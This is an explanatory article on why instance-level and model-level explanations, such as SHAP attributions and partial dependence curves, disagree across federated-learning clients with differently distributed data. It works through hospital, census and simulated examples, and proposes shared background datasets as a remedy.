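# Disagreement between instance-level and model-level explanations in federated learning, and how it can hide malicious clients

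## What are instance-level and model-level explanations, and what changes when clients hold different data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many data holders without pooling their data. Each data holder, or client, might be a hospital, a bank or a phone. It trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a coordinating server, which combines the copies into a shared model. An explanation of such a model describes what its outputs depend on. An instance-level explanation covers one output for one input, such as one patient's risk score, while a model-level explanation covers what the model relies on across many inputs. In a federated system, the two kinds of explanation can contradict each other, and so can two clients' explanations of the same prediction.

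Suppose seven hospitals share a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The hospitals publish a list of the features that matter most to the model, and the first is the patient's last creatinine reading, a blood test of kidney function. A doctor at one hospital asks why a particular patient has a high score. The software lists furosemide, a diuretic, as the most important feature and shows that the creatinine reading lowered the predicted risk. The two explanations may differ because one is wrong, because both are right about different things, or because somebody tampered with the model.

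The doctor is invented, but the setting is close to a real one. *Data heterogeneity in federated learning with Electronic Health Records* (Rajendran, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes kidney-injury and sepsis models built from the records of seven large US hospitals. The kidney-injury data covered 21,796 patients. When each hospital trained a model alone, the last creatinine reading was important at most of them, but its relation to the diagnosis differed between hospitals.

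### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds, and a round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random selection of clients and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data. It splits the data into small batches and, after each batch, shifts the model's weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. It may go through the data several times. The result is a client model.
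3. Each client sends its client model back, and keeps its data.
4. The server averages the client models into a new shared model, w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ. Here wₖ stands for the weights from client k, nₖ for the number of examples that client holds, and n for the total across the participating clients.

All the copies start a round from identical weights, which helps when they are averaged. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the average performed badly. When the two had started from the same weights, their average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Because the copies start each round identical, any difference between two client models at the end of it comes from the clients' data and the random order of the batches.

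The averaging weights each client only by how much data it holds. Rajendran and colleagues give patient counts from seven hospitals for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If all seven took part in a round, the largest would supply 27% of the average, with 89 sepsis cases among its 5,919 patients. The hospital with the most cases, 459 among 2,276 patients, would supply 10%.

In this basic form of FedAvg, the server never receives patient records, but it does receive each client's model separately, and that model can reveal a lot about the client's data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Common networks for this task have at least one weight per vocabulary word that changes only if the user has typed that word, so anyone who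 inspects the update can see which words the user typed.

Their remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' contributions without revealing any individual contribution. Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. For example, suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, have true values of 4, 7 and 5 for one weight and do all arithmetic modulo 100. If the masks are 30 for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 51 for B and C, and the first hospital in each pair adds the mask, the server receives 46, 28 and 42. It can't learn anything about a hospital's value from that hospital's number alone. But the three numbers add up to 116, which is 16 modulo 100, the sum of 4, 7 and 5. The full protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out halfway. In the keyboard example, the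 server would still learn that somebody typed a given word, but not who.

Secure aggregation protects privacy but makes explanation harder. Without it, the server can compare what two client models rely on. With it, the server holds only the shared model, so any comparison between clients depends on what they report, and a client can lie. Even the shared model is hard for the server to explain, because an explanation needs inputs and the clients hold them. Not all federated learning uses secure aggregation. The experiments in *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection in connected healthcare*, for instance, did not.

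### How client data differ

Most statistical theory is simplest when data are independent and identically distributed (IID). In federated learning, this would mean that every client's dataset looks like a random draw from one common pool, but real client data are usually non-IID. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) classifies the ways clients can differ, most of which appear among the seven hospitals.

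- Label skew: the outcomes have different frequencies. Sepsis occurred in 2% of patients at one hospital and 20% at another.
- Feature skew: the inputs differ, although the same input would mean the same thing everywhere. The survey's example is handwriting, where people write the same words with a different slant or stroke width. Among the hospitals, one had 88% of its patients in mixed medical-surgical units and another had 16%.
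- Quantity skew: some clients simply hold more data. The sepsis datasets ran from 2,276 to 5,919 patients.
- A different relation between features and labels: the same features can go with different labels, as when one phrase is praise in one region and an insult in another. Or the same label can come with different features, as with parked cars that are under snow in only some parts of a country.

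Explanations are hardest to compare when the relation between features and labels differs across clients. Rajendran and colleagues note that a heart-failure patient who develops kidney injury in a cardiac unit may receive furosemide, while a patient with septic shock and kidney injury in a medical unit may receive large amounts of intravenous fluid. A furosemide entry in the record therefore means something different in each unit. If only the feature distributions differ, a single shared model can in principle be right for every client. If the relation itself differs, some form of personalisation may be essential, according to the survey. Two client models that use furosemide differently may then each be correct about their own patients.

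Experimenters rarely have data from real hospitals, so they mostly split one ordinary dataset unevenly by class, which produces label skew but few other differences between clients. They usually draw each client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. For each client they drew class shares q from Dir(αp), where p holds the overall class shares and α controls how uneven the split is. With a very large α all clients have the same mix, and as α approaches zero each client has images of only one class.

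α is easier to picture as the probability that two images drawn at random from one client's distribution belong to the same class. With identical clients and ten equal classes, this probability is 10%. In the set-up of Hsu and colleagues, it rises to 18% at α = 10, to 55% at α = 1 and to 92% at α = 0.1. The same α can mean different splits in different papers, because Hsu and colleagues divide α equally among the ten classes. An experiment that gave each class the full α would produce a much milder split. At α = 0.5, the probability would be 25%, compared with 70% in their set-up.

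Uneven splits reduce accuracy. With five clients per round, each making one pass over its data, Hsu and colleagues found that FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% on the most uneven splits, compared with 86% for a model trained centrally. *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026) also reports that accuracy falls steadily as α shrinks, on every dataset it covers. Its federated classifiers were highly accurate when the data were IID, which points to the skew, rather than federation itself, as the cause.

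### SHAP and Grad-CAM

Most explanations in this field are attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. Two common methods are SHAP, used for tabular data, and Grad-CAM, used for images.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed SHAP so that the attributions add up. They start from the model's average prediction and account for the whole distance from there to the prediction in question:

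f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the prediction, φ₀ is the average prediction, and each other φ is the attribution of one of the M features. Suppose the average patient has a 10% risk of kidney injury and this patient has 34%. SHAP might assign +15 points to furosemide, +11 to low blood pressure and −2 to creatinine, which add up to the 24-point difference. Conceptually, SHAP reveals the patient's features to the model one at a time and measures how much each one changes the prediction. The change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players.

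The "average prediction" depends on which reference examples, or background dataset, the analyst chooses to stand in for the features not yet revealed. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions satisfies three reasonable requirements, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this holds only once the analyst has decided how to treat missing features. Two careful analysts can therefore compute SHAP values for the same patient and get different numbers if they use different background datasets.

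SHAP also produces model-level explanations. The analyst computes attributions for many patients, then ranks the features by the average size of their attributions. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* uses SHAP both for an individual patient and across patients. The same software could therefore produce both the published list and the doctor's answer in the kidney example.

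*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of filters. Each filter in a late layer produces a feature map, a small grid showing where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the score for one class, such as "pneumonia", and calculates how sensitive the score is to each feature map. It then adds the maps together, weighted by that sensitivity, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a heatmap that can be laid over the image.

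The heatmap is coarse. In the networks they used, the last layer's grid was 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels across on an image 224 pixels wide. The heatmap also shows only evidence for the class, because negative values are removed. Two models can therefore produce similar heatmaps for an X-ray even if one also found strong evidence against pneumonia elsewhere in the image. Unlike SHAP attributions, the heatmap's values don't add up to the prediction.

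### Two meanings of "local"

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "local". Explainability researchers call an explanation of a single prediction "local" and an explanation of the whole model "global". Federated learning researchers use "local" for whatever sits with a client and "global" for what the server builds. A "local explanation" may therefore be about one patient, one hospital's model, or both. An explanation can cover a single prediction or a whole model, and the model can be a client's or the server's, which gives four combinations.

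| | Shared model | Client model |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-level (one prediction) | Why the shared model puts this patient's risk at 34% | Why one hospital's further-trained copy puts the same patient at 20% |
| Model-level (many predictions) | The published list of features that matter most across all seven hospitals | The ranking of features for one hospital's copy, across that hospital's patients |

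In the doctor's case, it makes sense to ask first which model produced the score. If the hospital's software runs the shared model, the doctor is comparing two cells in the left-hand column, one patient's explanation and a summary of many patients. If it runs a copy that the hospital has trained further, the doctor is comparing opposite corners of the table, and the patient's explanation and the list describe different models.

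*Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* gives a clinical example of a disagreement along the bottom row. It compares feature importance at one health facility for the federated model and the facility's own model. For anaemia and malaria, the federated model relied on the haemoglobin value and the malaria test, as a clinician would. The facility's own model gave more weight to neck stiffness and age, and it failed to detect the two conditions. It is easy to tell which model is wrong here because clinicians already know which features matter for these conditions, but for most features no such independent knowledge is available.

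The term "local model" is ambiguous in another way. In FedAvg, a client's model starts as a copy of the shared model, but in the study by Rajendran and colleagues, each hospital trained its "local" model entirely alone. Disagreement between seven models that shared no training is weaker evidence about federated learning than the same disagreement between seven client models would be.

### Where the disagreement comes from

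Two explanations can disagree because of the reference data behind them, because one of them is a summary, or because the models really differ.

Clients that run the same model on the same patient can still get different explanations if their reference data differ. *Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration* (2022) describes this problem in a setting related to federated learning. If each data holder uses its own records as the background dataset for SHAP, and those records follow different distributions, the explanations may be inconsistent between data holders. The paper proposes a reference dataset that all of them could share.

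Summarising loses information in any model, federated or not. Suppose furosemide shifts the risk by 20 points for one patient in fifty and has no effect on the rest, so its average effect is 0.4 points. If creatinine shifts everybody's risk by 2 points, its average effect is five times as large and it ranks higher on the published list. Yet for a patient affected by furosemide, the drug shifts the risk ten times as much as creatinine does. The list and that patient's explanation are both accurate.

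Explanations can also differ because the clients' models have learned to use different evidence. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, describe "explanation drift", in which clients' models make identical predictions from different features. They warn that imposing one explanation on every client risks misdescribing how a particular client's model decides. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) examines circuits, the parts of a network that recognise a class. Clients with IID data converged on similar circuits, with an overlap of about 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each client's circuits also stayed stable from one round to the next, even under extreme skew (α = 0.05), so erratic training at the clients does not explain why FedAvg struggles with uneven data.

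An operator would want to know which of these is at work, because only a real difference between models is relevant to whether a client has learned something unusual or harmful. Research has given operators little help so far. In *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues (2024) searched five databases for work combining the two fields and found 37 studies from 2019 to April 2023. Of these, only 17 defined explainability and nine ran on a real federated network.

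Only one of the 37, Fiosina's study of predicted taxi journey times, measured how federated learning changes explanations. The client models ranked the features differently, but the attributions combined across clients agreed with those of a centrally trained model. Checking only the combined attributions would therefore have missed the disagreement among clients.

Lopez-Ramos and colleagues remark that the distinction between instance-level and model-level explanations "has received little attention" in this literature. They mention two of the four combinations, a model-level explanation of a client model and an instance-level explanation of the shared model. A study in their collection on detecting attacks in cloud systems came closest to covering all four. It compared explanations of single attacks at each client, of single attacks in the shared model, and of all attacks together in the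 shared model. The combined explanations were more general and harder to interpret, and they could lose patterns specific to one client.

The review's search is more than three years old, and later work has only begun to fill the gap. *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, on predicting delirium at eleven Austrian hospitals, left combining feature importance across hospitals to future work. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), on deepfake detection, found that earlier work had studied how non-IID data affects training but not how it affects the faithfulness of explanations, meaning how well they reflect what a model uses. *FedXCrop* (2026), on recognising crop diseases, measures the faithfulness of the shared model's explanations at controlled levels of skew.

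## Why can two clients explain the same prediction differently?

Two clients can run the shared model on the same patient and get attributions with opposite signs, even if nobody has made a mistake or cheated. This happens because each client normally has only its own records to use as the background dataset.

### How the background enters the calculation

SHAP needs a value v(S) for every set S of the model's M features, which is how far the prediction moves once the model has the patient's values for the features in S and no others. The attribution of feature i is then its Shapley value:

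φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change that feature i makes when it joins S.

The formula leaves v open. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, compare how several popular methods fill in the missing features. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, takes a record r from the background, keeps the patient's values for the features in S, and copies all the other values from r. It then averages the prediction over many such hybrids:

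v(S) = E_r[ f(x_S, r_rest) ] − E_r[ f(r) ]

If S contains only creatinine, for example, each hybrid has this patient's creatinine and another patient's blood pressure and drugs. Those other patients come from whichever hospital runs the calculation. The starting point φ₀ also changes with the hospital.

### The linear case

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M. When feature i joins a set S, its value switches from the background record's rᵢ to the patient's xᵢ, and every other term stays as it was. The prediction therefore changes by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Averaged over the background, the change is wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the background mean of the feature. This is the same for every S, and the Shapley weights add up to one, so

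φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

or weight × (feature value − background mean). Lundberg and Lee give this result for linear models with independent features, although with the v above it holds for dependent features too. (They also give φ₀ as b, which is right only if the weighted feature means cancel out. In general φ₀ is b + Σ wⱼμⱼ.)

Suppose a model has one feature with a weight of 2, the intercept b is 10, and the patient's value is 5. The prediction is 20 at every client. Client A's patients average 3 on this feature and client B's average 8, and the two clients hold the same number of records.

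| Background | Background mean | Average prediction (φ₀) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 3 | 16 | +4 |
| Client B | 8 | 26 | −6 |
| Both clients pooled | 5.5 | 21 | −1 |

Each row adds up to 20, as it should. The feature raised the prediction in client A's explanation and lowered it in client B's, although both explain the same model's result for the same patient.

An attribution therefore doesn't measure how strongly the model uses a feature. A third client with a mean of 5 would report zero, even though the weight would still be 2. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model that adds two features. SHAP can give these features different attributions even when their values are equal. Other researchers had criticised this as a violation of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable because a value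 further from its mean contributes more to an unusual prediction. In a federation, though, the mean depends on the client. The same model may give furosemide a large attribution for a treated patient in a unit that rarely uses the drug, but will give it almost none for the same patient in a cardiac unit where almost everybody receives it.

### Averaging the clients' explanations

In the table, the pooled attribution of −1 is the average of +4 and −6. Merrick and Taly prove that, for nonlinear models too, the SHAP values against a whole background are the average of the SHAP values against each background record on its own. This is because the function v is itself an average over background records. The Shapley formula only multiplies values of v by fixed numbers and adds them up, so averaging before or after applying it gives the same result.

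The pooled data of a federation are a mixture of the clients' data, in which client k has a share nₖ/n. It follows that

φᵢ(pooled) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) φᵢ(client k)

FedAvg uses these weights to combine models. The clients could therefore compute the pooled explanation without pooling any data, whether the model is linear or a neural network. Each client would explain the prediction against its own records and send its attributions to the server, which would average them. Because the server needs only a sum, secure aggregation could hide each client's explanation.

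Averaging requires every client to see the input. Ducange, Marcelloni and colleagues (2024) reject it for this reason in *Consistent Post-Hoc Explainability in Federated Learning through Federated Fuzzy Clustering*. A hospital would have to send the patient's record to all the others and wait for their answers, which is slow and undermines the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide.

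Averaging attributions over many reference records can also hide large effects that cancel out. Merrick and Taly explain a model's forecast of 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. On average, the hour of the day received an attribution of only 3 rentals, but it had the largest attribution of any feature against more than 60% of the reference records. When they grouped the references, the hour contributed +140 rentals compared with a group of quiet hours, which averaged 28 rentals, and −247 compared with a group of busy hours, which averaged 375. If one client held the quiet hours and another the busy ones, their explanations would give the hour opposite signs, and the hour could seem unimportant in the pooled explanation.

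### When the averaging rule fails

The rule requires the right weights, a single model and the v defined above.

The weights for averaging clients' attributions are the easiest part to get wrong. If client A holds three times as many records as client B, the pooled mean in the linear example is 4.25 and the pooled attribution is +1.5. A plain average of the two clients' attributions is still −1, which has the wrong sign.

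In *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations*, Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues (2025) weight each client by the quality of its model and explanations instead of by the size of its data. Weighting by faithfulness consistently beat a plain average in federations of 12 to 16 clients, but the two performed about equally well with 50 to 150 clients. If all the clients explain the same model, such weights are equivalent to a background in which some clients' records count more than others. The resulting explanation may well be more faithful, but in general it won't match the one the pooled data would give.

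The rule also fails if each client explains its own model after further training. Suppose client A's model has a weight of 2 and client B's has a weight of 1. Their attributions are +4 and −3, which average +0.5. FedAvg would give the shared model a weight of 1.5, and its attribution against the pooled background would be −0.75.

The last condition concerns v. The literature is confusing on this point because Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with a different v(S), which averages the prediction only over cases that match the patient on the features in S (conditional SHAP). They introduced the hybrid-record version, often called marginal SHAP, as an approximation that is easier to compute.

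Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. The two features are always equal in the data, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. Learning that x₂ = 1 therefore reveals that x₁ = 1, which raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Conditional SHAP gives x₂ an attribution of 0.25, while marginal SHAP gives it zero. Merrick and Taly show how misleading this can be with a hiring model that accepts all men and nobody else. In their data, most of the men and none of the women are good at lifting. Conditional SHAP splits the credit for a strong man's acceptance equally between his sex and his lifting ability.

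Averaging fails for conditional SHAP because the matching records needn't come from the clients in proportion to their size. Suppose client A has the data from Janzing and colleagues' example, so x₂ receives 0.25. Client B is equally large, and x₁ is again 1 in half its records, but x₂ is independent of x₁ and equals 1 in only a tenth of the records. At client B, x₂ therefore gives no information about x₁ and receives zero. The two clients' values average 0.125, but the pooled data give 0.21, because five-sixths of the pooled records with x₂ = 1 belong to client A.

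Researchers disagree about which version is better. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal SHAP is conceptually right because it measures what happens when somebody changes the model's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites the opposing argument, that marginal SHAP can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Some hybrids then combine values that no real patient could have. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes the choice depend on the purpose, with the marginal version for questions about the model and the conditional version for questions about the system the model describes. For comparing clients, the marginal version seems better to me in one respect, because a feature the model ignores gets zero at every client, whatever correlations the client's data contain.

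Clients whose data follow the same distribution can also disagree by chance. In the bicycle example, Merrick and Taly used 100 randomly chosen references and estimated the hour's attribution at −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to +15. With the full test set as references, the interval shrank to between 0 and about 5. Two clients with 100 references each could easily report opposite signs, so attributions without intervals are weak evidence of a real difference between clients.

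### Experiments with skewed clients

The first demonstration comes from *Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration*, in which Bogdanova, Imakura and colleagues divided US census records between two users who jointly trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. High earners made up 90% of the first user's 7,811 records and 3% of the second user's 24,650. When both users explained the prediction for the same person, marital status had a positive attribution for the first user and an equally large negative one for the second. The researchers picked this case by hand and designed the split as a worst case, so the example shows that such conflicts can happen but not how often.

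Ducange and colleagues ran a broader test in 2024, with ten clients and four datasets. One dataset, Abalone, contains measurements of 4,177 sea snails. The task is to predict the number of rings in a snail's shell, which indicates its age, from seven features such as shell weight. They gave the clients different amounts of data and ordered the clients by average ring count, from client 0 with the youngest snails to client 9 with the oldest. The clients trained one neural network with FedAvg. Its typical error was 2.09 rings, compared with 2.01 for a network trained on all the data in one place. Each client then explained the shared network's predictions for the same test snails, using 50 cluster centres from its own data as the background.

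For test snail 3259, chosen at random, the network predicted 11.61 rings. Clients 0 and 9 gave attributions of opposite sign for every feature. Additivity partly explains this, because a client's attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on its background data. If that average is below 11.61 for client 0's young snails and above it for client 9's old ones, the two totals must have opposite signs. Additivity doesn't require the attributions for every feature to differ in sign, although here they all did.

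On three of the four datasets, however, the clients with the most representative data produced explanations about as close to the full-data explanation as those from a purpose-built common background. Ducange, Marcelloni and colleagues found sign conflicts in a classification task too in their 2026 extension, *Federated SHAP*. Their model distinguished nasal from oral vowels, and for one recording the clients' explanations differed on whether two of the five features raised or lowered the model's output.

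### Building a common background

If different backgrounds cause the conflict, the clients can remove it by agreeing on a single background. Bogdanova and colleagues used the median of a synthetic dataset that both users already shared as the background. Across five datasets, this reduced the average discrepancy between the users' attributions by a factor of at least 1.75. On the census data, it fell from 0.07 to 0.04. The discrepancy didn't reach zero because each user transforms its data in its own way before passing them to the shared model, so the two users were explaining slightly different functions.

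Ducange and colleagues wanted a background that also resembles the real data, and built one by federated clustering:

1. The server picks 50 random cluster centres and sends them to the clients.
2. Each client calculates how strongly each of its records belongs to each cluster. In this "fuzzy" clustering, a record can belong partly to several.
3. For each cluster, the client sends back the total of these memberships and a sum of its records' feature values, weighted by membership.
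4. The server combines the totals into new centres, and the process repeats until the centres stop moving.

Everyone uses the 50 final centres as their background. Given the same starting centres, the procedure finds exactly the centres that ordinary clustering would find on the pooled data.

All clients now get identical explanations by construction. To check whether these explanations are any good, Ducange and colleagues compared them with explanations that used the entire training set as the background. They measured the difference with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared differences. On Abalone it was 19.5, compared with 176.1 for a background of random values within each feature's range. Over 418 test snails and seven features, the typical difference per attribution was about 0.4 rings, compared with 3.3 rings for the random background. The largest attributions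 for snail 3259 were between 2 and 4 rings, so an error of 3.3 would make an explanation useless.

Ordinary clustering of the pooled data into 50 centres also gave a distance of 19.5, and 100 centres reduced it to 14.4. The remaining error therefore comes from summarising thousands of snails in 50 points, not from federation. Even for the snail with the largest discrepancy, the common background preserved the sign and rank of every feature. Explaining the test set took about a minute with 50 centres and 46 minutes with the full training set.

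Random values are an easy baseline to beat, however. In the 2026 extension, Ducange and colleagues added a stronger baseline, in which clients add random noise to their records before sharing them. With little noise, this method was about as accurate as clustering, but it needed a far larger background and gave weaker privacy. With heavy noise, it was often worse than random values.

Clustering works poorly for images because an average of many photographs is usually a blur. Ducange and colleagues instead had the clients jointly train an image generator to produce the common background. Each client trains two networks on its own images, one that produces synthetic images and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the server averages the clients' versions. The team tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with three clients that had not taken part in training.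 Two of them had no examples of the digit 6. When all three explained the same 6 using their own images as the background, their heatmaps differed substantially. With 6,000 synthetic digits instead, the explanation was close to the one computed with the full data, and using 60,000 made almost no difference.

With the synthetic digits, the explanations wrongly gave some importance to the blank border around the digit, while the full-data explanation gave it none. Every client that uses these digits as background data will get the same error, so perfect agreement between clients doesn't mean an explanation is correct.

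A common background may also leak information. Bonsignori and colleagues object that sharing the reference set with the server puts clients' privacy at risk and breaks the rules of federated learning. Ducange and colleagues reply in effect that the server sees only totals, and that it could reconstruct a client's records only if it knew how many the client held and that number was small relative to the number of clusters. The federation can exclude clients with so few records. This addresses reconstruction, but a cluster centre in a sparse region could still lie close to one unusual patient's record.

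All these methods leave the shared model as it is. Wasif and colleagues intervene earlier and align the clients' explanations during training.

### An error, or an answer to a different question?

Ducange and colleagues treat the conflict between clients as a defect. They define an accurate explanation as one that matches the result from the pooled data, and by that standard most clients' explanations are inaccurate. Bogdanova and colleagues want explanations to agree so that a person whose records are with two data holders doesn't receive contradictory explanations from the same model. They add that if collaboration has corrected a bias in one holder's data, the explanations shouldn't bring it back.

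On the other reading, both clients are right. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" E(f(x)) is an average over some population, and each client has a different one. Client A explains why the patient's score is high compared with the average for client A's patients, and client B explains why the same score is low compared with the average for client B's. Even Ducange and colleagues describe the clients' conflicting explanations as "technically valid for each local dataset".

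Merrick and Taly go further and argue that the person asking should choose the comparison. If a student asks why an essay received a B+, it is more useful to compare it with essays that received an A− than with all essays. In another example, a model rejected a loan applicant with a predicted default risk of 28%. Compared with all applicants, the applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio had attributions of about zero. Compared with accepted applicants, these features added 2, 2 and 3 percentage points to the predicted risk. An applicant who wants to know why the loan was refused would learn more from the second explanation, although the first uses more data.

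The mathematics of Shapley values doesn't determine which background is right. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses a background made only of counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the input that would have led to a different outcome, and the standard properties of Shapley values still hold. The pooled background has no special status. If client A's patients all have values near 3 and client B's all have values near 8, the pooled mean of 5.5 isn't close to any patient's value.

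The second reading better describes what SHAP computes. It is a mistake to report that "this feature lowered the risk" without adding "compared with our patients". A doctor who wants to know why a patient stands out on the ward has good reason to use the ward's own records as the background. But a patient with records at two hospitals, or a regulator comparing the hospitals, needs a common background.

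An operator who suspects that two client models differ can compute both attributions against the same baseline. In the earlier example, the client models with weights of 2 and 1 had attributions of +4 and −3. Against the pooled mean of 5.5, these become −1 and −0.5. The gap shrinks from 7 to 0.5, so most of it came from the clients' data, and only the remaining 0.5 reflects a difference between the models.

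## Why can a model-level summary contradict the individual explanations behind it?

With a common background, clients' explanations for a single patient agree. The model-level summary can still contradict that patient's explanation, even if one analyst computes both from the same model and records, because condensing thousands of explanations into a list or a curve discards most of their information, which can include the direction of an effect.

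### One feature at two clients

In the furosemide example, we can define the effect as the change in predicted risk when a patient's record switches from "no furosemide" to "furosemide". Suppose the effect is +1 point for every patient at client A, which holds 90% of the data, and −1 point for every patient at client B. The server could summarise these effects in several ways.

| Summary | Result | What it discards |
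|---|---|---|
| Signed mean, weighted by records | +0.8 | Effects that cancel out |
| Signed mean, counting each client once | 0 | Effects that cancel out, and the clients' sizes |
| Mean absolute value | 1.0 with either weighting | Direction |
| Top-k list, the k features with the largest mean absolute values | Furosemide, if 1.0 is large enough | Direction, size and every feature below the cut |
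| Partial dependence curve, the average prediction at each value of the feature | Rises by 0.8 | Differences between patients |
| Merged rules | Depends on which rules survive | Rules that lose to other rules |

A reader can't tell from any of these numbers that furosemide lowers the predicted risk for every patient at client B. The +0.8 looks like a mild increase for everybody. The 0 is worse because it looks as if the model doesn't use the feature, so an engineer might remove a feature that moves every prediction by a full point.

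Publishing the signed mean and the mean absolute value together helps a little. The gap between them is twice the average size of the negative effects across all records, so with a mean absolute value of 1.0 and a signed mean of +0.8, that average is 0.1 points. But the two figures would be the same whether the negative effects were concentrated at particular clients or a tenth of the patients at every client had an effect of −1, and only a breakdown by client can distinguish these cases.

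The signed mean of a feature's SHAP values is nearly useless as a summary. In a linear model, SHAP measures each feature value relative to the background mean, so the feature's attributions average to zero over the background patients, whatever its weight. Ranking features by mean absolute value avoids this cancellation, but it drops the sign, so the direction of each feature's effect has to be determined separately.

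*FedNAMs* (Nanda, Balija and Sahoo, 2025) uses both ways of weighting clients. Its model gives each feature its own small neural network and combines the outputs, so an analyst can plot one curve per feature. The server weights the client models by the amount of data, as FedAvg does, but the formula for the combined curves weights all clients equally. With clients as unequal as A and B, the combined curve could be flat while the shared model's curve rises.

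Nanda and colleagues trained the system on 1,025 heart disease records, with three clients. The predicted risk rose with age in some client models and fell or fluctuated in others. Chest-pain type also had a weaker or reversed effect at some clients. Yet the table of contributions gives age scores of 4.1, 3.6 and 3.4 at the three clients, so a reader would conclude that the clients broadly agree. Each client had fewer than 350 records, so some of the difference between the curves may be due to chance.

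### Interactions

A feature can have opposite effects at two hospitals that share a model because features interact, so the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the shared model adds x × u to the predicted risk, where x is 1 if the patient received furosemide and 0 otherwise, and u is +1 for patients in a cardiac unit and −1 for everyone else. If all of client A's patients are in a cardiac unit and none of client B's are, furosemide raises the predicted risk at A and lowers it at B, as in the example above.

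Both hospitals run the same model here, but their mixes of patients differ. If a share p of a hospital's patients are cardiac, its average effect is 2p − 1. A hospital with 60% cardiac patients would report +0.2, although no patient has that effect. A shared background doesn't resolve the conflict, which is between the summary and client B's patients.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) classifies how a feature can act on one prediction. Some of its categories have a model-level counterpart, such as "amplified", where the rest of the record strengthens the feature's effect. The two categories without a counterpart are "gated", where the rest of the record weakens or switches off the feature's effect, and "reversed". Both are visible only in individual instances.

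An additive model like the one in *FedNAMs* can't represent interactions between features. If the true relation contains an interaction, each client's curve for a feature includes the interaction's average effect among that client's patients. Clients with different patients then get different curves, and the plot doesn't show the other feature responsible for the difference.

### Average curves and individual curves

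To draw a partial dependence curve for, say, creatinine, an analyst sets creatinine to the same value z in every record, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of z:

PD(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(z, restᵢ)

Here restᵢ stands for the other features of record i. Combining them with a chosen value of the feature being studied produces the same kind of hybrid record that marginal SHAP uses. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed plotting one curve per record instead of averaging, and called the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves.

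They demonstrated the difference on 1,000 simulated records from the equation

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂·[x₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if x₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The slope of x₂ is therefore +5 for about half the records and −5 for the rest. After they had trained a model on these data, its partial dependence curve for x₂ was almost flat, which suggested that x₂ hardly mattered. The individual curves rose or fell steeply.

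This example extends to federated learning. If a share p of a client's records have x₃ ≥ 0, the client's average curve has a slope of −5 + 10p. The slope is +4 for a client with p = 0.9 and −4 for a client with p = 0.1. If the two clients have the same number of records, their pooled curve is flat.

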